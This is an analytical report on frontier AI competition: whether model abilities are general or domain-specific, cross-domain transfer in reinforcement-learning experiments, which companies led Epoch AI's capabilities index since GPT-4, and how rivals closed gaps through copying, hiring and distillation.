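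Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents without investing similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised practice tasks may be stronger evidence, although training on those tasks could also bring large gains in other domains.

The two worlds don't correspond exactly to the explanations for leads. In a deep world, better data could produce a lead in everything, since it would raise the single ability. In a contingent world, a better learning algorithm could also produce a broad lead, as long as the company had training material for every field. But investing in one field could not produce a broad lead in a contingent world, where, as Epoch AI puts it, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for."

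### Removing the effect of time

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date is also unusually good at coding. The study used 19 models' scores on five tests: two of mathematics and one each of coding, graduate-level science and general knowledge. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

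So the general component isn't just an effect of time. But this doesn't establish that gains carry over between domains, because some developers have far more money than others. If a company can afford more data and computing power in every field, its models will do well on every test compared with others released around the same time, even if no gains carry over.

Krakauer's main claim is that the general component has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Among later models, it accounted for only 64% on four of the tests. Krakauer attributes this decline to developers beginning to specialise after first following the same recipe of larger models and more data.

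The evidence for this is weak, though it would fit the data explanation well. The 64% comes from four models, and no second component was larger than expected by chance. The older tests were also becoming too easy. When most models score above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise, so correlations fall even if no developer is specialising.

Krakauer also subtracts the general component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this effect, because a model that is above its own general level on some tests must then be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation has to be around −0.25, whether or not models gain in one skill at the expense of another.

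*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a larger and more recent sample, taken from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The sample had complete results on twelve tests for 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different effort settings. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance. In a factor analysis, a related method that excludes variation specific to a single test, adjusting for release date cut the leading factor's share from 75% to 60%, but the uncertainty is so large that the true effect could be zero.

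Zhu then tried predicting the scores on one test from the scores on the other eleven. For four tests of professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance. Summarising the other scores with three numbers instead of one raised this only to 81%, and the improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Each prediction could also draw on the other three work tests. Zhu didn't try hiding all four at once, which would have been a harder test of whether academic ability carries over to paid work.

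Agents' abilities may be less uniform across tasks. *Messier* (2026) compares 55 models on five groups of agent tasks: programming, research and reasoning, business workflows, operating graphical interfaces, and calling software functions. The first component accounts for 55% of the variance, and three are needed to reach 80%. These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because with only five groups, each component would account for 20% even if the groups were unrelated. The 55% therefore indicates a much weaker general component than Epoch AI's, which accounts for half the variance across dozens of tests.

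### How much companies differ

If companies specialise, their models should depart from the general pattern in consistent directions. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looked for this in 34 models that ten companies released between June 2024 and March 2026. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond had a correlation of 0.72, and the line that fitted them best was

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

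Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench, so the formula predicts about 88% on GPQA. It scored 91.3%, slightly better at science than expected from its coding. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 points above the formula's predictions and OpenAI's 3.1 points above. Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points below, so they were better at coding than expected from their science scores.

The averages fit the companies' reputations, but they exaggerate the differences between the best models. Anthropic's average includes older and smaller models that were far below the line. Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on SWE-bench and only 3 points apart on GPQA. Changing a single model's settings can make a bigger difference than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 1.8 points below the line at its standard setting and 6.0 points above it with more reasoning time.

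A company's position can also change quickly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, but Opus 4.6 was above it. DeepSeek's models fell from 11.2 points above the line to 4.7 below it over four releases. Amin attributes this drop to a permanent change in pretraining, but DeepSeek's later V4 Pro was above the line again. Differences that vanish within a release or two are more likely to reflect a company's priorities than its abilities.

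### Practising one subject and testing another

In a training experiment, researchers can give a model extra practice in mathematics, change nothing else and measure the effect on its coding. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using Guru, a collection of tasks in mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They took 3,000 tasks from each domain and used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

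The models' performance in mathematics, coding and science improved after reinforcement learning in almost any subject. Their performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless they were trained on that subject. The pattern was similar for both sizes of model. Cheng and colleagues think the difference between subjects arises because pretraining had already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in any subject could bring that knowledge out.

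Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *When Domains Interact*, a follow-up on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They trained the model on 5,000 tasks from one domain at a time. The table shows how many percentage points its score changed between the start and end of training.

| Practised | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
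| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training the model on logic improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did, but only training on logic made it good at logic.

These results suggest that much of the gain in mathematics came from using existing knowledge more reliably. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. On a maths competition, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so it could already solve those problems occasionally. On logic puzzles that pretraining had probably not covered, training enabled the models to solve problems that the untrained ones couldn't.

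Cheng and colleagues found that training models on other subjects helped with easy maths and coding tests but much less with hard ones, such as a maths olympiad qualifier and recent programming contests. Frontier developers compete mainly on hard problems, so a company's lead in coding may do little to help it catch up with rivals who are ahead in maths.

### Transfer or learning how to answer?

Small untrained models often fail because they don't give their answer in the required form. Reinforcement learning in any subject can fix this, and the improvement then looks like transfer. GPQA, the science test in the table, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. Yang and colleagues' models started at 8 to 11%. Practice on mathematics raised the score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, so the gain is almost no evidence that the model learned any science.

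In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, coding and puzzles. Training only on coding raised the model's score on a set of logic-grid puzzles from 0.3% to 31%, but lowered its score on another kind of logic puzzle from 18% to 14%. If coding had improved the model's logical reasoning in general, both scores should have risen.

Li and colleagues also show that scores depend heavily on the wording around a question. A model trained on puzzles scored 73% on a maths test when the instructions matched those used in training, and 3% when they didn't. Frontier models follow instructions much more reliably, so they have little left to gain from matching instructions. The small experiments therefore probably overstate how much skills would transfer in frontier models.

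Another weakness is that all these researchers used Alibaba's Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen's mathematics but did much less for other model families. If almost any training improves Qwen at mathematics, it is a poor choice for measuring how much training on other subjects improves mathematics.

### The method affects how far gains spread

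*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B on the same set of maths problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and the other learned to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The researchers tested both copies on maths, on other reasoning tasks such as coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

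| Average score | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both greatly improved the model's mathematics. But imitation cut its score on the simpler tasks by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it. In coding, reinforcement learning raised the score from 30% to 41%, and imitation lowered it to 22%. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing open models and found a similar difference between the two methods.

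The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it changes the model less. Imitation pulls the model towards another model's style, even on questions unrelated to mathematics. Measurements support this explanation, since the copy trained with reinforcement learning changed much less than the copy trained by imitation, both in its internal activity and in the probabilities it gave to each word.

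About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 11% to 65%. Part of that rise may again come from the model learning how to answer. The damage from imitation is harder to dismiss, because the model could do those tasks before.

In this experiment, the two copies practised on the same problems, but one became better at nearly everything while the other improved at maths and got worse at general skills. Two companies with the same maths data could therefore end up with leads of very different breadth. The result also suggests that a company that distils a rival's maths solutions may not acquire the rival's other strengths, and may lose some of its own.

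### When subjects interfere

Training in one subject can also harm another. Li and colleagues trained their model on different combinations of subjects and compared its scores with those of the untrained model. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Practised | Maths | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Coding | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |
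| Maths and puzzles | +27.2 | −22.6 | +40.7 |
| Maths and coding | +24.7 | +7.6 | +16.3 |
| Puzzles and coding | +9.6 | +7.4 | +46.1 |

The worst result was in coding, when the model was trained on mathematics and puzzles. Adding coding tasks prevented the loss, and the model trained on all three subjects had the best overall average. But the model did best at puzzles when it was trained on puzzles alone.

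The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained only on science scored 38% on the science test. When they then trained it on mathematics, its science score fell to 25%, the same as guessing. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 41%. Compared with models trained on a single subject, a model trained on a mix of mathematics, science and logic from the start did slightly better at science, much better at logic (95% to 88%) and about two points worse at mathematics.

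Cheng and colleagues also found that a model trained on all six of their domains generally matched or beat the specialists. However, it was trained on all the specialists' tasks, so it had six times as much training as each of them. The experiment shows that one model can perform well in all six domains, but not that a company could achieve this on the budget for training one specialist.

Interference in these experiments therefore looks mostly like forgetting. A model loses a skill after long training on other things, but keeps it if some practice continues. If this also holds at the frontier, a strong coding model doesn't have to be weak at mathematics. But the developer needs tasks from every field it cares about just to preserve the skills its model already has. This situation is closer to the contingent world than to the deep one.

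### Merging specialists

Some developers train specialists on purpose and then combine them. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 describes the procedure:

1. Start with several copies of the same pretrained model.
2. Give each copy a large amount of reinforcement learning in one domain, such as mathematics, programming or searching the web.
3. Have each specialist write solutions to tasks in its own domain.
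4. Train a single new model on all these solutions.
5. Give that model further reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

DeepSeek reports that after the fourth step the combined model was only slightly worse than each specialist in its own domain, and that the final step removed most of the remaining difference. The fourth step is a form of imitation, which did a lot of damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Imitation probably does less damage here because the solutions cover many domains at once, so the model keeps practising all of them.

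Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used on-policy distillation for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. The specialist models served as teachers, grading the combined model's own answers. This keeps the training closer to what the combined model would already write, which is probably also why reinforcement learning preserves other skills.

Merging lets separate teams work at the same time, each with settings that suit its subject. A coding task may need hours of work with tools, while a maths problem needs only a long chain of thought. If one team's training goes wrong, the others don't have to start again.

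The success of merging is evidence against a strict trade-off between domains. If skill in coding took up capacity needed for mathematics, the combined model would be clearly worse than the specialists. But the procedure is also evidence against strong transfer. If practice in mathematics made a model excellent at programming and web search, DeepSeek wouldn't need to train specialists in those subjects. It seems that a developer has to train for each ability but can then combine them all in one model.

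Combining skills in this way is easiest for rich companies. A company that can afford every specialist could lead in every field with little transfer between them and no method its rivals lack. Its lead would look like the result of a general research advance, though it came from many separate investments.

### A task nobody has trained for

Epoch AI suggests telling the deep and contingent worlds apart by testing models on something so unusual that no developer has trained for it. The models with the most general ability should still do best in the deep world, but general ability should be a poor guide in the contingent world, because no company has paid to improve that particular skill. The models should come from the same few months, so that differences in age alone don't produce a correlation.

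The biggest obstacle to testing whether gains carry over is that outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. Even if someone invents a board game for the test, a developer may already have generated thousands of similar games as practice tasks. Only the developers could check, and they keep their training data secret.

Choosing tests fairly is also difficult. Epoch AI suspects that tests attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If researchers mostly hear about the unusual tasks that strong models fail, they will conclude that abilities are less related than they are. A test also stops being unusual once it becomes well known, because developers can start training for it.

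The task must also be neither too easy nor too hard. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.65 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Developers release few frontier models within any few months, so a single test might be inconclusive even if the deep world were real. Researchers would need many unrelated tasks, all new to every model.

Even an unfamiliar task requires some familiar skills. To play a new board game, a model has to read the rules, keep track of the pieces and plan several moves ahead, and developers train for all of these. A model that does well on a new task may have one general ability, or enough separate skills to cover most of what the task requires.

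A developer could run a better experiment on its own models by leaving one whole field, such as accounting, out of post-training, training a second copy with that field included, and comparing the two on difficult accounting work. If the copies did about equally well, practice in other fields would have been enough. The developer would have to pay for an extra round of post-training and deliberately make a model that might be worse, and it would have little reason to publish the result.

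## Overall leads since GPT-4 and how rivals closed them

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. According to Epoch AI, the longest lead since GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median lead since GPT-4 is about seven weeks.

Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, but many of them replaced a model from the same company. The lead therefore passed between companies fewer than 17 times, although The Decoder reported that it had "changed hands 17 times" by June 2026.

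### The lead by company

Epoch AI published every model's score and release date, so a recount is possible. After GPT-4, 16 models scored higher than every earlier model. The seventeenth is probably Claude Opus 4.6. It also beat every earlier model, but GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released the same day, scored 0.3 points higher.

Only eight of the 16 models took the lead from another company. The other eight were OpenAI models that overtook an earlier OpenAI model. The table groups the leading models into periods when one company led without interruption.

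| Company in front | Took the lead with | Date | Points above the previous leader | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 1.0 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 0.7 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 1.2 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 6.6 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 2.2 | 22 |
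| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.2 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.0 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 1.3 | 180, up to the release of Claude Fable 5 |

Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led for 662 of 831 days, or 80% of the time. Anthropic led for 124 days and Google for 45, neither for more than 12 weeks at a time. Individual models held the lead for a median of only seven weeks, but OpenAI was usually the company in front, often by very little.

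OpenAI may owe some of this to how it releases models. Five of its 12 leading models since GPT-4 were "Pro" versions, which use extra computing power on each answer. They scored 0.5 to 2.7 points higher than the ordinary versions. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 would have led by less than a tenth of a point for a week in April 2026, and Fable 5 would have taken a clear lead of 2.4 points in June. A company can therefore gain a narrow lead by selling a more expensive way to run a model it already has, without new training data or methods.

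### Narrow margins and changing scores

Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 on some versions of Epoch AI's index but not on others. In the table used for the count, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 161.0. In another fit, Fable 5 is ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. ProPakistani reported at the time that Epoch AI had ranked Fable 5 first, by 161 to 160, and that this was Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

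The plausible range is 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5. These ranges overlap almost completely, but they are a poor test of which model is better. Both extend about three points below the score and eight or nine above it, probably because much of the error affects both models in the same way. If the scale were wrong at the top, both scores would move together and their order might not change. A better test is to refit the index many times on resampled data and count how often one model beats the other. Epoch AI didn't require a significant difference when measuring the leads, and says that doing so would moderately lengthen several of them.

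Refitting Epoch AI's scores has already changed which developer led at the end of 2025. On the scores used at the time, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, so Google still led. On the 2026 scores, OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, which cuts Google's lead to 23 days from a considerably longer period.

Two leads were much larger than the rest. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by more than six points, while the other 14 models each raised it by between 0.5 and 3.4. Together, the two accounted for 12.7 of the 35.5 points the record gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. One new training method, which OpenAI introduced over about three months, thus accounts for more than a third of the rise.

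### The second half of 2026

The lead changed more often after June. Lee puts Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, so Anthropic was ahead just before GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September. Claude Opus 5.5 tied it in October, and Fable 5.2 took the lead in November. The lead therefore passed between companies at least three times in about five months, compared with eight times in the previous 27 months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards, and Hong names it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the ECI.

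Google also briefly led Artificial Analysis' index. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) ranked Google's model first on 28 October, when only selected users could try it. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third.

In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first instead, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, and left out some large parts of the economy, such as government and real estate.

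The commercial ranking was different again. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from April 2026, describes the company to beat as first OpenAI, then Google, then Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI in business revenue after its coding tool became popular. OpenAI led the ECI throughout that spring. Many business customers evidently cared more about having the best model for coding than about a point or two on a general index. Several business leaders also told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long-term commitments to any one model.

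### What put each leader in front

GPT-4's long lead may have come largely from computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, about five times as many as Anthropic used for Claude 2 and 26 times as many as Meta used for Llama 2 70B, both released a few months later. The Decoder suggests that the 352 days measure how long rivals needed to match a model that was far ahead at launch.

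The cause of Claude 3 Opus's lead is unknown. The model beat GPT-4 by only a point, almost a year later, so Anthropic may simply have reached a similar scale without discovering anything new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, may have overtaken GPT-4o with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its rough guess for o1 implies about 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o. If those figures are right, Anthropic's lead came from better data or better methods, but nobody outside the company can say which.

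Of the leads since GPT-4, OpenAI's lead with o1 has the best-documented cause. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, which makes this lead the clearest evidence that research can produce one.

Google attributed Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance to a much better base model and better post-training. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, gave the same two reasons for Gemini 3 Pro. Both stages involve data, methods and computing power, so we can't tell from these statements which of the three produced the gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably combined reasoning, which Google had copied from OpenAI, with Google's own strength in pretraining, since the model beat o1 by two points.

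The causes of the 2026 leads are just as uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record by 3.4 points, more than any model since o1, and it seems to have been OpenAI's first flagship since GPT-4.5 with a fully retrained base. The timing suggests that pretraining helped. Anthropic's Kaplan credits the company's progress mostly to algorithms, a term that may include data, but hasn't said why Fable 5 or Fable 5.2 took the lead. OpenAI hasn't explained Astra's lead in enough detail to separate the effect of data from that of methods.

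Computing power used in training is a poor guide to which models led in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher. GPT-4.5 also took far more computing power than o1 but scored five points lower. These estimates are uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for the biggest training run to have produced the best model.

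### How soon rivals match a leading model

A model's lead ends either when a rival catches up or when its own developer replaces it. The time it takes any other company to match the model's score is therefore a more useful measure of competition than the length of its lead.

| Leading model from OpenAI | First model from another company to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
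| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 |
| o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| o3-pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 (0.3 points short) | 47 |

OpenAI released 12 leading models between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and their median lead was 78 days. Rivals matched eight of them in less than three months.

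Rivals caught up too quickly for copying to be the full explanation. If a training run takes about three months, a company that matches a rival's model after 47 or 56 days must have started training its own before it could study that model. Anthropic was probably already training Fable 5 when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. It could have adjusted the last stages of post-training in response, since those take less time, but most of the model's ability must have come from work already under way.

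Many changes in the lead may therefore have little to do with one company having something its rivals lack. Two companies that improve at the same rate but release models in different months will take turns leading. Suppose each improves by 14 points a year and releases a model every four months, with two months between the two companies' releases. Each new model will then beat the other company's latest by a little over two points, and the lead will change every two months, even though neither company has better data or methods. The record between OpenAI and Anthropic since June 2026 looks rather like this.

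o1 is different. Its release put OpenAI more than seven points ahead of the best model from any other company, and rivals needed months to respond.

### How DeepSeek reproduced reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and 34 days after the full version of o1. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, above o1-preview (135.9) and o1-mini (136.6) but below o1 (142.7). It was the first model from another company to beat both of OpenAI's September 2024 models.

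OpenAI had revealed that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and that performance kept improving with more of it, but it hadn't revealed the algorithm or the tasks. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought, so DeepSeek couldn't train a model to imitate them.

DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. It had a strong pretrained model, V3, and its own reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, which it had published before o1-preview came out. GRPO has a model attempt the same problem many times and scores each attempt against the group's average. Older algorithms needed a second large model to estimate how well an attempt should go, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computing power.

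In its paper on R1, DeepSeek says it first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without worked solutions to imitate. It rewarded the model for correct answers and correct formatting. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to write a much larger set of examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with the 74% that OpenAI had first reported for o1.

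According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1. Epoch AI also says many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated. For example, the cost of the final training run doesn't include failed experiments or building the team.

DeepSeek reproduced the method OpenAI had discovered within months, but it didn't catch up. OpenAI gained 13.5 points between GPT-4o and o1, while DeepSeek gained 6.7 between V3 and R1, though V3 had started about four points above GPT-4o. The May 2025 update to R1 scored 142.0, still just below o1. By then OpenAI had released o3, which was five points better.

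Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in March, 194 days after the release of o1-preview. OpenAI's lead in reasoning therefore lasted a little over six months, far less than the 15 to 25 months it might have lasted without copying.

### Copying and hiring

Epoch AI considers three ways for a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power to keep up. The company can find new methods and improve its data faster than they do, copy their innovations, or train on the outputs of their models. Only the first can put it ahead, but the other two could bring it close enough to take the lead with a good idea of its own.

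Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both companies become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in computing power remains.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies innovate faster, because richer companies can run more experiments and pay for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Scarcity may still push poorer companies to try risky ideas that save a lot of computing power, whereas richer companies lose a lot of money if an idea fails in a very large training run.

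Copying works partly because a breakthrough shows other companies that a problem has a solution. Before o1, a company that put most of its researchers on reasoning was taking a gamble, but afterwards it could be fairly sure that the effort would succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had done it. The effect extends beyond language models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

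Developers still need to run experiments even when they know what to build. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they have to work out a great deal for themselves. Leaders and rivals also learn from each other. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers, and researchers have moved both from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral and from universities and small companies to large ones.

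Meta may be the best recent test of whether hiring researchers can close a gap. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, about 12 points behind the leader. Meta then recruited heavily from its rivals for a new AI division, and in April 2026 its Muse Spark scored 154.6, about three points behind. That was a gain of more than 21 points in a year, much faster than the frontier. But Meta also has enormous computing resources and had bought 49% of the data contractor Scale AI, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the new researchers. They presumably also brought knowledge of which data to collect.

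### What distillation can and can't copy

Epoch AI thinks the third route, training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The method needs little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, which is still well under 1% of a training set of 30 trillion tokens.

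DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME, on MATH (a set of easier competition problems) and on GPQA, the graduate-level science test:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
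| Distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Smaller models keep some abilities much better than others. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 95% as many MATH problems as R1 but correctly answered only 69% as many science questions, and guessing would get 25% of those questions right. Science questions depend more on knowledge, and a small model can't store as much of it. A company that checked only its MATH score would therefore overestimate how close its model was to R1.

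DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, and 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate R1. For a small model, imitating a stronger model therefore works better than extensive reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek had to train R1 by reinforcement learning before any model could imitate it, and the distilled model still performed worse than R1.

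The savings from distillation are hard to measure across many abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation accounted for only part of that saving. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and people preferred the larger model's answers only 56% of the time, but GPT-5 mini is four points behind on the ECI. Epoch AI's rough conclusion is that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold if the model has to be good at everything.

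A company can distil only a model it can use, so a leader is harder to follow if it sells its best model to a few selected customers or doesn't sell it at all. Even after distillation, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) of its own to reason well in many different settings, so followers still have to build or buy RL environments and pay for the computing power to use them.

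### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. An earlier analysis found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The method favours the followers. For each day, Epoch AI identified the most recent leading model that the best open model might plausibly have matched. It counted a match if the open model scored higher in as few as 5% of the resampled versions of the index. When Epoch AI required a higher score in the main version, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

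Even an estimate of six or seven months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at improving public scores. The index also leaves out closed models that companies haven't released.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open, so the seven-month average and the four-month figure for open models describe largely the same companies. The two figures cover different periods and use different rules for deciding when one model has matched another, so the gap between them doesn't mean that Chinese companies are slower than developers of open models.

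At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. By May, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had roughly matched Gemini 3 Pro, which had led until 11 December. Under the rule Epoch AI used for Chinese models, that is a lag of just over five months.

A follower that is always six months behind improves as fast as the leader but never catches up. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed roughly constant because the difference in computing power has too. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Copying and distillation may keep the followers from falling further behind.

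### Does fast catch-up mean that data drives progress?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that data drives most of the progress. A company can extract data from a rival's model by paying to use it and saving the answers, but it can't extract the settings of the training run, the engineering tricks or the small improvements to the network's design. If those secrets drove most of the progress, Patel reasons, open models would be much further behind than four months.

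Distillation copies a model's abilities regardless of what produced them. Suppose two companies have the same maths problems, and one finds a better learning algorithm that raises its model's score from 60% to 80%. The other trains on the better model's solutions and reaches 75%. Within weeks, it has used data to close most of a gap that came entirely from research, without learning anything about the algorithm. Fast catch-up by distillation is therefore about as likely if research drives progress as if data does.

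Patel is right that small engineering improvements are hard to extract from a model's answers, but researchers who change jobs can take those improvements with them. The most valuable methods are often simple enough to describe in a sentence. One is to reward the model for correct final answers, and DeepSeek had this working at large scale four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview.

R1 is a particularly difficult case for the argument. OpenAI had hidden its models' chains of thought, the data that would have been most useful to copy. DeepSeek still caught up with o1-preview by doing its own reinforcement learning, so in this case the method spread faster than the data. DeepSeek may have benefited from other outputs of OpenAI's models, some of which were widespread on the web by then, but those can't have taught its model to reason the way o1 did.

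Patel's argument also concerns followers, most of which have never led. When Anthropic matches OpenAI in 47 days, it has hardly had time to collect OpenAI's outputs and train a new model on them. Distillation therefore explains little of why the lead passes between the largest companies, even if it explains much of why open models aren't further behind.

Depue and Patel agree that data drives progress, though Depue expects the opposite result, that leads will last longer because each company will own data that the others can't get. But if a company trains a model on a bank's private records and then sells access to the model, a rival can pay to collect answers that show the resulting skill. The lead will last only if distillation from those answers works badly for that skill or the company restricts who can use the model.

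Both are possible. The losses on science questions suggest that distillation copies knowledge less well than it copies ways of solving problems, and private records are mostly knowledge. But a large rival wouldn't have to fit that knowledge into a 7-billion-parameter model. Companies have also begun to limit access to some of their best models, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon.

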